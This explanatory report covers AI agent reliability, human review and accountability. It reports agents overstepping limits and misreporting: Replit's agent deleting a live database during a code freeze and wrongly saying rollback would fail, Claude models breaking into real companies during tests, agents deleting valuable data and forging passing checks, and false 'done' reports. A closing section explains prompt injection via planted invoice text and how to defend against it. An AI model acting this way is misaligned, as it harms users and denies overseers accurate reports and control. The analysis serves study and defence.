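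If nobody can recognise the tasks B fails, it fails every customer with a gift card, and asking again doesn't help. A can even be the better choice where software checks each result and can undo a failure, as with well-tested code, because four attempts nearly always include a success. Retrying doesn't work for refunds, because the first attempt may already have paid the wrong person.

### Results from repeated trials

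Real models differ in much the same way. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. An attempt passes only if the database ends up in exactly the right state, and a few tasks also have requirements for the final message.

| Model | Average success | Tasks passed every time | Tasks passed sometimes | Tasks never passed |
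|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have nearly the same average score, but GPT-6 Astra is closer to agent B and Kimi K3 to agent A. Kimi K3 has a much higher pass@20, at 94% against 71%, but there are far fewer tasks that it always completes.

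Some of the variation comes from the simulated customer, which words its replies differently from one run to the next. Real customers also vary their wording, so the results are still relevant, but they reflect this variation as well as the model's own inconsistency.

Other tests show similar gaps. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models five attempts at each of 467 tasks that involve calls to other software. The share of tasks a model completed at least once (pass@5) ranged from 85% to 92%, while the share it completed all five times (pass^5) ranged from 42% to 86%. *Bank-World* (2026) gave models eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. A Gemini model completed 19 tasks at least once but none all eight times, and a Claude Opus model completed 17 at least once and 6 every time.

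### Four dimensions of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) propose a fuller set of twelve measures covering four dimensions of reliability, based on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | Question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing each time? | Outcomes, mix of actions, order of actions, use of resources |
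| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Success after tool failures, changed data formats and reworded requests |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it is right? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Share of tasks without a violation, severity of violations |

The outcome consistency score for a task with success rate p is (2p − 1)². Agent A scores 0.36 on every task and agent B scores 1, although their average success rates are equal. Each robustness score is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the success rate under normal conditions, so an agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9.

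Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing and files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that other researchers had checked for errors. They ran each model on every task five times. They also reworded each request in five ways, simulated tool failures and changed the format of the tools' data.

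Reliability rose much less than accuracy over those two years. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most models handled tool failures and changed formats well, but many were sensitive to how the request was worded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

The combined reliability score probably makes progress look slower than it was. It averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and most models were already near the maximum on two of the three robustness measures. It also penalises an agent for reaching the right result by different steps, a variation that matters to an auditor but not always to a customer. The low consistency of outcomes is better evidence of a problem. GPT-5.5 was one of the newest models in the study, and Princeton's results page for it, *Agent*,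 lists an overall consistency score of 0.61 on one of the two tests and 0.84 on the other.

These measures are needed because, at today's success rates, equally capable models can differ in reliability as much as GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 do. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent capable enough never to fail would also be reliable, but no current model is close to that on realistic tasks.

### How bad are the failures?

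Most of an agent's failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out, so a count of failures says little about the damage. Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety as

1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations),

where a minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a severe one has a severity of 1. They leave this score out of the overall average so that good results elsewhere can't hide a rare disaster. The safety score can hide one too, though. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks and an agent that commits a severe one in 1% both score 0.99.

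Newer models broke fewer rules in the τ-bench tasks, and severe violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind.

A task can also count as a success even though the agent caused serious harm while doing it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a program. It deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. It then finished the program, and the test recorded a success.

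### Does the agent know when it is wrong?

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, for example if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures. Agent A could report 80% confidence on every task and be perfectly calibrated, but that wouldn't help anyone find its mistakes. If agent B reported 100% on the tasks it succeeds on and 0% on the others, its confidence would identify every failure.

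Rabanser and colleagues report that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

Their overall measure of predictability, the Brier score, combines the two. It takes the squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), averages this over all tasks and subtracts the result from 1. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 79.5% of tasks in one of the tests and scored 0.84. An agent that succeeded as often and reported 79.5% confidence every time would get

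1 − 0.795 × 0.205 ≈ 0.84.

So a score of 0.84 can look good even if the agent's confidence is no help in finding its failures.

Discrimination, or how well an agent's mistakes can be told apart from its correct answers, affects how much work people have to check. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of questions about medical records correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To raise accuracy to 76%, a person had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, probably because Sonnet 5's mistakes were easier to pick out.

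### How errors build up over a long task

Small error rates add up over the steps of a task, as they do over a list of grading criteria. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, all 50 steps of a task succeed in

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%

of attempts. To get through all 50 steps 95% of the time, it would need to be right on about 99.9% of them. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to time. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The essay offers this constant failure rate as a baseline to compare real agents with.

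Real agents can depart from the baseline because they sometimes notice and fix mistakes. Steps also aren't independent, since an agent that understands one part of a job is more likely to understand the next.

Wan and colleagues tested the independence assumption. They measured how often each model completed single subtasks, then multiplied those rates to predict its success on chains of 20. The prediction was 41%, but the models completed 74% of the chains. The 74% figure leaves out most of the chains that no model ever completed. The grader also checked only the last subtask and the earlier ones it depended on, so some earlier mistakes didn't count. The true gap is therefore probably smaller than 33 percentage points.

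Rahman and colleagues studied mistakes step by step in 2,518 agent runs. In software tasks, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step, but 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In tasks done through a computer terminal, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Errors therefore cluster, which leaves more runs free of errors than if the same number of errors occurred independently. At the software rates, about 4.8% of steps are wrong in the long run, and about 21% of 50-step runs would have no errors, compared with about 9% if errors were independent.

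The clusters also show that agents often fail to recover from a mistake. After a first mistake, they still solved the task in 72% of software runs but only 19% of terminal runs. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback from failing software tests, which exposes mistakes the agent has overlooked. When nothing was visibly broken, agents noticed their first mistake in only about one run in seven. *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a survival game, similarly found that most eventually recovered from explicit errors but struggled without an error message.

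Agents may ignore evidence of a mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model examine 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, the trajectory contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents repair their mistakes.

In the same paper, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. The formula for independent steps doesn't describe a failure like this, in which one mistaken belief spoils every later step.

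The 61% figure is probably too pessimistic for work with good tests and clear error messages. It is a more reasonable starting point for office work with little feedback, if the 99% comes from the same kind of work.

### What changes after launch

An agent that passes its tests can become less reliable without anyone editing its instructions. One cause is a new model version, which is why one team that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running. Li and colleagues' results suggest how large the effect can be. If an organisation switched its agent from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra and kept the same instructions and tools, average success on the study's tasks would fall from 65.4% to 58.3%. The number of tasks the agent completed on every attempt would rise from 128 to 231, but it would fail every attempt at 102 or more tasks that it had previously completed at least once.

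GPT-6 Astra scored more than twice as high as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on AutomationBench, so it isn't a weaker model in general. A new model can be better overall and still be worse with a particular set of tools and instructions. However, Li and colleagues compared models in one test set-up and did not follow a live system through an update.

Tools and websites change too. The models in the Princeton study mostly coped when a tool returned data in a different order or wrote dates differently. A website redesign that adds a checkout step is a bigger change, and the researchers acknowledge that they covered only some of the changes a live agent encounters.

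The requests can also change. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, distinguish single unusual inputs from drift, a lasting shift in what the system receives. Drift is most serious when it changes the right answer. For example, if a shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, an agent that relies on old cases will approve refunds it should refuse. They don't measure how often this happens, but their conceptual argument shows why a test before launch is not enough.

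An organisation can rerun a fixed set of tasks after every update to check whether a new model or tool has broken something. The fixed set won't reveal a change in what customers ask, so the organisation also has to add recent cases.

### Why "done" is weak evidence

An agent that fails usually finishes the same way as one that succeeds. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 85% of them, the agent ended the conversation normally, with a final message and no open question. In 67%, it had also changed at least one record, and its last tool call had returned no explicit error.

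In one attempt, an employee called Daniel asked for permission to edit an internal system that he could only read. The agent tried to grant it, but the tool returned an error because he already had some access. The agent should have removed the old permission first. Instead, it told Daniel that it had updated his access, although nothing had changed.

A short calculation shows how little a normal ending proves. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time, all its successes end normally, and so do 85% of its failures. After a normal ending, the chance that the task succeeded is

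0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.85) ≈ 82%,

barely more than the 80% before anyone read the message. An explicit claim of success might be somewhat better evidence, since some of the normal endings may have been honest refusals. But the model that made the mistake also writes the report, and it works from the same record. If it wrongly believes that a refund went through, it will report that the refund went through, and a confident tone only reflects that belief.

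Some false reports are fabrications rather than honest mistakes. Rahman and colleagues found agents that submitted placeholder results or forged a passing check, most often in open-ended scientific tasks with no automatic test to expose them.

Agents also rarely report that they are stuck. In Wan and colleagues' chains of 20 subtasks, agents asked for clarification or reported a problem in only 7 of 219 failed runs. These figures exclude two simulated environments with unusually strict grading. In 169 of the failed runs, the agent did the work correctly but gave a wrong or incomplete final answer. Nearly all of these came from two other environments, so the exact share is a poor guide to other work.

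Better evidence has to come from outside the agent's own account, such as the payment provider's record of a refund.

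## How much human review does an agent need, and does the review work?

An agent's own report is weak evidence that it succeeded, so most organisations have people check at least some of its work. Picking the right cases and noticing the mistakes in them matter more than how much of the work people check.

### Four forms of oversight

A person can approve actions before the agent takes them, watch the agent as it works, review the finished result, or check a sample of cases afterwards.

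| Form | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | A harmful action, before it does any damage | Steps the agent left out; harm from several actions that each look harmless |
| Live monitoring | An agent heading in the wrong direction | Mistakes that look normal, or that happen while nobody is watching |
| Review of finished work | Wrong or incomplete results | Damage already done; faults that the result doesn't show |
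| Spot checks | A high error rate or a recurring fault | Most individual errors |

Approval suits actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email. Some platforms offer more than a yes-or-no choice. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents lets a person either confirm a proposed action or take it back and change the details. But people can judge an action only from the information in the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that requests often show a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run. Approval also takes time. Approving 400 tool calls at 15 seconds each takes 100 minutes.

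Monitoring an agent as it works can catch an early mistake before it wastes a long run. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents produce plans, tool calls and results faster than anyone can follow. Many users don't try to keep up. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Software can monitor the agent instead and alert a person to possible problems, but the alert may come too late, as it often did with Alibaba's frustrated customers.

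Someone who reviews finished work can take more time, but can't always see where a fault lies. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Wang and Wang in which people gave a coding agent feedback based only on the visible output of its program. The agent never completed a full task, because many faults in the code could produce the same output.

Spot checks mainly measure the error rate. If 200 of 1,000 cases are wrong, a random sample of 50 will contain about 10 of them and miss the other 190. If only one case in the 1,000 is wrong, the sample has a 5% chance of including it.

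### What 300 reviews can achieve

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 cases and gets 800 right, and the organisation can afford to review 300. Reviewers correct 90% of the errors they see. If the organisation chooses the cases well, so that the 300 include 150 of the 200 errors, the final accuracy is

(800 + 0.9 × 150) / 1,000 = 93.5%.

A random 300 would include only about 60 errors, which gives

(800 + 0.9 × 60) / 1,000 = 85.4%.

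The same amount of work therefore removes 135 errors in one case and 54 in the other.

Both results hold only if reviewers never change a correct answer to a wrong one. If they wrongly change 5% of the correct answers they see, the figures fall to about 92.8% and 84.2%. This matters more as agents improve. If an agent gets 980 of 1,000 cases right, a random sample of 300 would contain about 6 errors and 294 correct answers. Reviewers would fix about 5 errors and create about 15, so the review would lower accuracy.

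### Choosing a policy and testing it

An organisation rarely knows in advance which 300 cases to pick. In September 2026, Chatrath and colleagues published READY, a procedure for finding an oversight policy and checking that it works. The organisation first sets a reliability target, such as 76% of cases correct after any review, and collects cases with known answers. It then takes the following steps.

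1. It runs the agent on all the cases and divides them at random into two halves.
2. On one half, it looks for the cheapest oversight policy that meets the target.
3. It freezes that policy, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the remaining cases.
4. It applies the policy to the other half. The agent qualifies only if the lower end of the confidence interval for reliability reaches the target.

The expected reliability of a policy that sends some cases to people is

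c × a + (1 − c) × h,

where c is the share of cases the organisation accepts without review, a is the agent's accuracy on those cases, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right.

Chatrath and colleagues tried this with 16 systems and 750 questions about patient records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent finds the evidence and gives a verdict with a confidence percentage. Under the policy, every case below a set confidence level goes to a clinician.

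GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, the two models compared earlier, were each right in about 73% of cases without review. To qualify at 76%, GPT-5.4 needed a clinician to review 39.2% of its cases, which seems like a lot of work for a gain of about three percentage points.

The researchers added a five-point margin to the 76% target and chose policies that reached 81%, because a policy that only just meets a target on the cases used to choose it will often miss the target on new ones. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of policies qualified with this margin and only 46% without it. On the unseen cases, estimated reliability was 82.8% for GPT-5.4 and 85.6% for Sonnet 5, with the lower ends of the intervals about three points below those estimates. The review raised reliability by much more than three points, and part of the review served to give confidence that the result would hold.

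The agents' stated confidence was also a weak guide to their errors. In randomly chosen pairs of one right and one wrong answer, GPT-5.4 had put more confidence in the right one about 60% of the time and Sonnet 5 about 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. Clinicians therefore had to review many correct answers to find the wrong ones. Some systems also used only a few different confidence percentages. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five, and no threshold short of reviewing every case met the target. GLM-5.2 reached an estimated 76.2% with review of only 10.9% of cases, but it failed because the interval extended down to 72.5%.

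### The reviewers nobody tested

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right, whatever the agent had answered, and no clinician reviewed any cases in the study. The share of cases needing review at the 76% target changed a great deal when they repeated the analysis with other assumptions.

| Reviewed cases that end up right | Review needed, GPT-5.4 | Review needed, Claude Sonnet 5 |
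|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

With perfect reviewers, the two models need almost the same amount of review. The gap of nearly ten points under the 90% assumption therefore depends on both how good the reviewers are and how well each model's confidence predicts its mistakes.

The models' near-identical accuracies come from the half of the cases that the researchers used to choose the policies. On the other half, the paper's breakdown by verdict implies accuracies of about 69% for GPT-5.4 and 75% for Sonnet 5. This gap helps to explain why Sonnet 5 ended up more reliable, but it doesn't explain the difference in review, since the thresholds came from the first half.

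A target of 76% is low for medical work, and at 85%, every system needed human review of more than 90% of cases. The need for review also rose when the researchers counted a correct verdict as a failure if the investigation behind it had a serious flaw. Under that rule, the average share of cases needing review across the targets rose from 53.0% to 69.8%.

The authors work for Scale AI, which sells evaluations of AI systems and would benefit if companies adopted a procedure like this. The method is sound, and others are free to use it. Its main weakness is the assumed 90%, which experiments with real people suggest can be far too high.

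### Approval by habit

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code normally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Most commands are safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic ran an experiment to check.

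The 1,053 professional testers hired for one coding study were not told which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check, a program that examines each tool call before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only 6 commands that the check would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

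Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in an environment made for the study, where their mistakes had no consequences for them, and people may take more care with their own files. The comparison also doesn't count the harmless commands that each side refused, so a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Even so, a block rate of 13.6% for clearly dangerous commands is so low that routine approval is probably a poor safeguard despite these objections.

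The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Tiredness is the obvious explanation, although the later figure may also include more people who click quickly, since they get through more requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that, because of such fatigue, a system that asks about every action can be less safe than one that asks rarely. By Anthropic's figures, if people see 100 dangerous commands after a long run of harmless requests, they stop about 5. If a filter passes on only 60 of the 100, but few enough harmless requests to keep people fresh, they stop about 10, which is still very few.

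Other evidence suggests that asking people less often isn't enough to make them careful. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

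| Who decides | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model passes doubtful actions to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

In the second arrangement, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to people, who approved almost half of them. In the third, people could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when asked. Yan found that people felt about equally in control under all three arrangements.

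Some of these approvals may have been sensible. A person might be glad of $12 travel insurance she forgot to ask for, and 88% of those who approved every action let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. The blocking rates therefore measure how strictly people kept the agent to its task, not how many mistakes they made. People were much stricter here than in Anthropic's experiment. They had plain descriptions of each action, a short session, and seven chances to notice something odd instead of one.

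Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that pressure to deliver is another reason people approve agents' work routinely. A long record of approvals may only show that people were busy, so it is a poor reason for an organisation to stop asking for approval.

Some users turn off approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files, 105 of which involved a failure of user review. In 80 of these the agent had blanket approval, and in 31 the request lacked the information the user needed to decide. A few reports involved both. The collection contains only accidents, so it can't show how often blanket approval leads to one.

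### Missing mistakes in finished work

People also tend to accept a machine's answer even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 aviation study by Skitka and colleagues in which people cross-checked less when they had an automated aid, and a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI system's wrong answer. The EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be aware of this tendency. Awareness alone may not help much, because reviewers often believe they have checked properly even when they haven't.

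Dissanayake and colleagues tested this with 36 programmers, who each completed six small tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied tests didn't catch. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 such tasks (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

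If reviewers in the worked example corrected 39% of the errors they saw instead of 90%, the 300 well-chosen reviews would raise accuracy to only about 85.9%. Reviewers who corrected 90% would achieve roughly the same accuracy with 300 reviews chosen at random, so the lower correction rate would roughly cancel the benefit of careful selection.

Knowledge of the work seemed to help. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. More frequent users of agents did no better. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference overstates how much longer careful checking takes. But an organisation that allows six minutes for each review probably shouldn't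 expect reviewers to catch as many faults as they would in eleven.

Seeing the agent fail made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. When a hidden fault came right after a task where the agent's code had failed the tests, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one faultless task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second group contained only six people, so the size of the drop is unreliable.

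Better displays help less than one might hope. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, participants used the standard display, a long list of the agent's steps. One participant asked for a pizza and then added two side dishes. The log listed three items in the basket and the participant believed it, but the basket contained only two. In another task, 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer.

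The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the final study, people found errors faster with the display but were not noticeably more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The study had twelve participants, too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. Still, the result suggests that reviewers' speed and confidence are not reliable measures of how well a review screen works. Many participants who accepted a wrong answer explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

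These are laboratory studies, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the field for relying heavily on artificial checking tasks. Workers who know their customers and will have to deal with the consequences may do better, but they may also do worse, because faults or dangerous commands were certain to appear in both coding experiments, while in daily work people may go weeks without seeing one.

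An organisation can measure how many errors its reviewers correct by adding a few cases with known errors to their queue, much as Anthropic did with its testers. The share they correct can then replace the assumed 90% in a calculation like READY's. Telling reviewers what they missed may also help. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks, the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could explain some of the improvement.

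### Will people keep the skill to review?

If people review better when they know the work, delegation could gradually weaken the review it depends on. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, the operator gets less practice and becomes less able to step in when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same is happening with AI agents. They recommend that employers rotate people through oversight work and preserve their skills in the task itself, and that developers build in pauses for thought.

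The argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence about agents. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research about earlier automation, studies of chatbots and essay writing, and developers' own accounts. One of the 12 people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". To measure the loss of skill, researchers would have to follow workers for months or years and compare those who delegate with those who still do the task. The risk is probably greatest for people who start their careers as reviewers and never learn to do the work by hand.

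### How oversight changes with experience

People give an agent more freedom as they gain experience with it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses use of Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. New users let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

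Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each step to watching for trouble. That is possible, but users who no longer get approval requests can object only by interrupting. Not every interruption catches a mistake. Users most often stepped in to supply missing context or a correction (32%), and in 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The 9% figure also doesn't measure how many bad turns went uninterrupted. Experienced users are also the people who liked the product enough to keep using it.

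The same study covers about a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. In 73% of them, a person appeared to be involved in some way, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Human involvement was more common in the simplest tasks (87%) than in the most complex (67%), where approving each step takes longest. A language model classified each call separately, without information about any checks elsewhere in a company's systems. Almost half of the calls were for software development, so the averages may not apply to other work.

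These figures predate 14 August 2026, when Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. The agent goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Do organisations allow unreviewed changes?

Some surveys suggest that companies are becoming more cautious. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that support for letting agents change live systems without human review fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. The technology news site VentureBeat surveyed respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents. Both figures include organisations that already allowed this for specific low-risk agents or changes, based on automated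 tests alone (32% in August), and those building systems to allow it within a year (24%).

A 19-point fall in one month is more than one would expect from companies changing their minds. VentureBeat surveyed different people each time, all readers or panel members who had chosen to take part. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them from organisations with autonomous agents. It also included more people with the final say on AI purchases. Plumb notes that support fell among these buyers too, from 88% to 61%, so the change in job roles can't explain the whole drop. The two groups of respondents may still have differed in other ways, such as company size or the work their agents do.

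The share of respondents who expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%, though the same doubts apply to this comparison. Respondents had some reason for caution. Among August respondents whose organisations test AI systems before release, 61% said that within the past year an agent or other language-model feature had passed those tests and then caused a failure that affected customers.

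## What happens when an agent exceeds its task, and who is responsible?

An agent can harm a customer by doing its job badly or by doing something outside its job. IMDA uses "erroneous actions" for mistakes, such as booking an appointment on the wrong date, and "unauthorised actions" for anything beyond the agent's permitted scope, such as skipping an approval that company policy requires.

An unauthorised action can still have the right result. Suppose the shop's agent is allowed to refund up to $100 on its own but has to ask a worker about anything larger.

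| | The shop owes this money | The shop does not owe it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent refunds $60 | Correct and authorised | Wrong, but within the agent's authority |
| Agent refunds $150 without asking | Correct, but unauthorised | Wrong and unauthorised |

A test that checks only the final payment would pass the $150 refund, because the shop owed it. But an agent that ignores the limit to pay a valid claim may also ignore it to pay refunds the shop doesn't owe.

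An agent's authority also differs from its access. If the payment tool accepts a $150 refund that the agent isn't authorized to issue, only the agent's instructions prevent the refund. A similar gap between access and authority led to the deletion of a live database in July 2025.

### A deleted database

Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that a code freeze was in force, meaning nobody was to change the live system. According to SFist (2025), the agent also had a clear instruction to show all proposed changes before making them. The agent deleted the live data anyway, including records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

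The agent then told Lemkin that rolling the database back to an earlier state would not work, but he recovered the data himself. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable records. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but that is no better as evidence than an agent's claim that it has finished a task.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said it "should never be possible". The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation probably matters most, because it works even if the agent ignores an instruction.

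An agent can also be hard to stop. CIANum's *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a note written with the French data protection authority, the CNIL, mentions an employee of a large technology company whose agent deleted many of her work emails. She had trouble stopping it remotely. The note recommends an emergency stop button that the user controls.

### Attacks on real companies during tests

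In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's computer. Its instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions also did not list which systems the model could attack. Anthropic had run the models without the usual safeguards against hacking, to measure what they could do.

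| Model | What it did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic found the incident months later |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's | It took user data, deleted records and carried on after recognising that the company was real |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | It stopped when it recognised that they were real |
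| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package | The package ran on 15 real systems, and the model used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database |

The package was public for about an hour before the software repository's security systems removed it, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic halted its security tests and notified the affected organisations. The two organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

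In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, because the models kept referring to the real internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. In September, it withdrew that judgement and said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. It now faults the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing and for pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

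Anthropic based the new judgement partly on experiments in which it restarted a model partway through an incident and changed the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was significantly less likely to attack when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model continued in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop, which Anthropic had presented in July as encouraging, may have been luck.

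Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to hack anything. That is reasonable for the break-ins, but agents can be reckless in other tasks too. The agent that deleted weeks of experimental results in Rahman and colleagues' study was only trying to build a program. Anthropic was also investigating its own products, and it has arranged for METR to investigate independently.

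### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

An outsider can also make an agent exceed its task by planting instructions in material the agent reads, which security specialists call prompt injection. For example, a supplier's invoice might contain a sentence telling the reader to send the customer list to an outside address, and an agent processing the invoice may treat that sentence as part of its job. The scaffold labels which parts of the model's input are the organisation's instructions, the user's request and the results of tool calls, but the model may still follow an instruction that appears in the wrong part. A worker might never notice the planted sentence, because documents and web pages can contain text that does not show on screen.

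The attack does harm only if the agent reads text an outsider can write and has a tool that does what the outsider wants. IMDA therefore considers an agent that browses the web more exposed than one that reads only documents maintained by trusted staff. It suggests mapping every route that untrusted data can take through a system. At the shop, one such route runs from the customer's message to the refund tool.

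Filters can catch some hidden instructions. CIANum says an organisation can filter the input to every model call an agent makes, not just the user's first request. Filtering the first request alone would miss the invoice attack, because "process this invoice" is harmless. CIANum acknowledges that no method is infallible.

If the agent saves the hidden sentence in long-term memory, it may follow the instruction again in later cases unrelated to the invoice. CIANum recommends giving each agent a separate memory and letting stored information expire, which would limit how far the instruction could spread and how long it could last.

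### Narrow permissions, reversible actions and logs

Limits on access protect against both hidden instructions and the agent's own mistakes, because they work regardless of why the agent attempts an action. IMDA recommends giving each agent only the tools and data its task requires, for a limited time. As a rule of thumb, an agent should have no more authority than the person it acts for. Under that rule, nobody at Anthropic could have authorised an attack on another company, whatever the instructions said.

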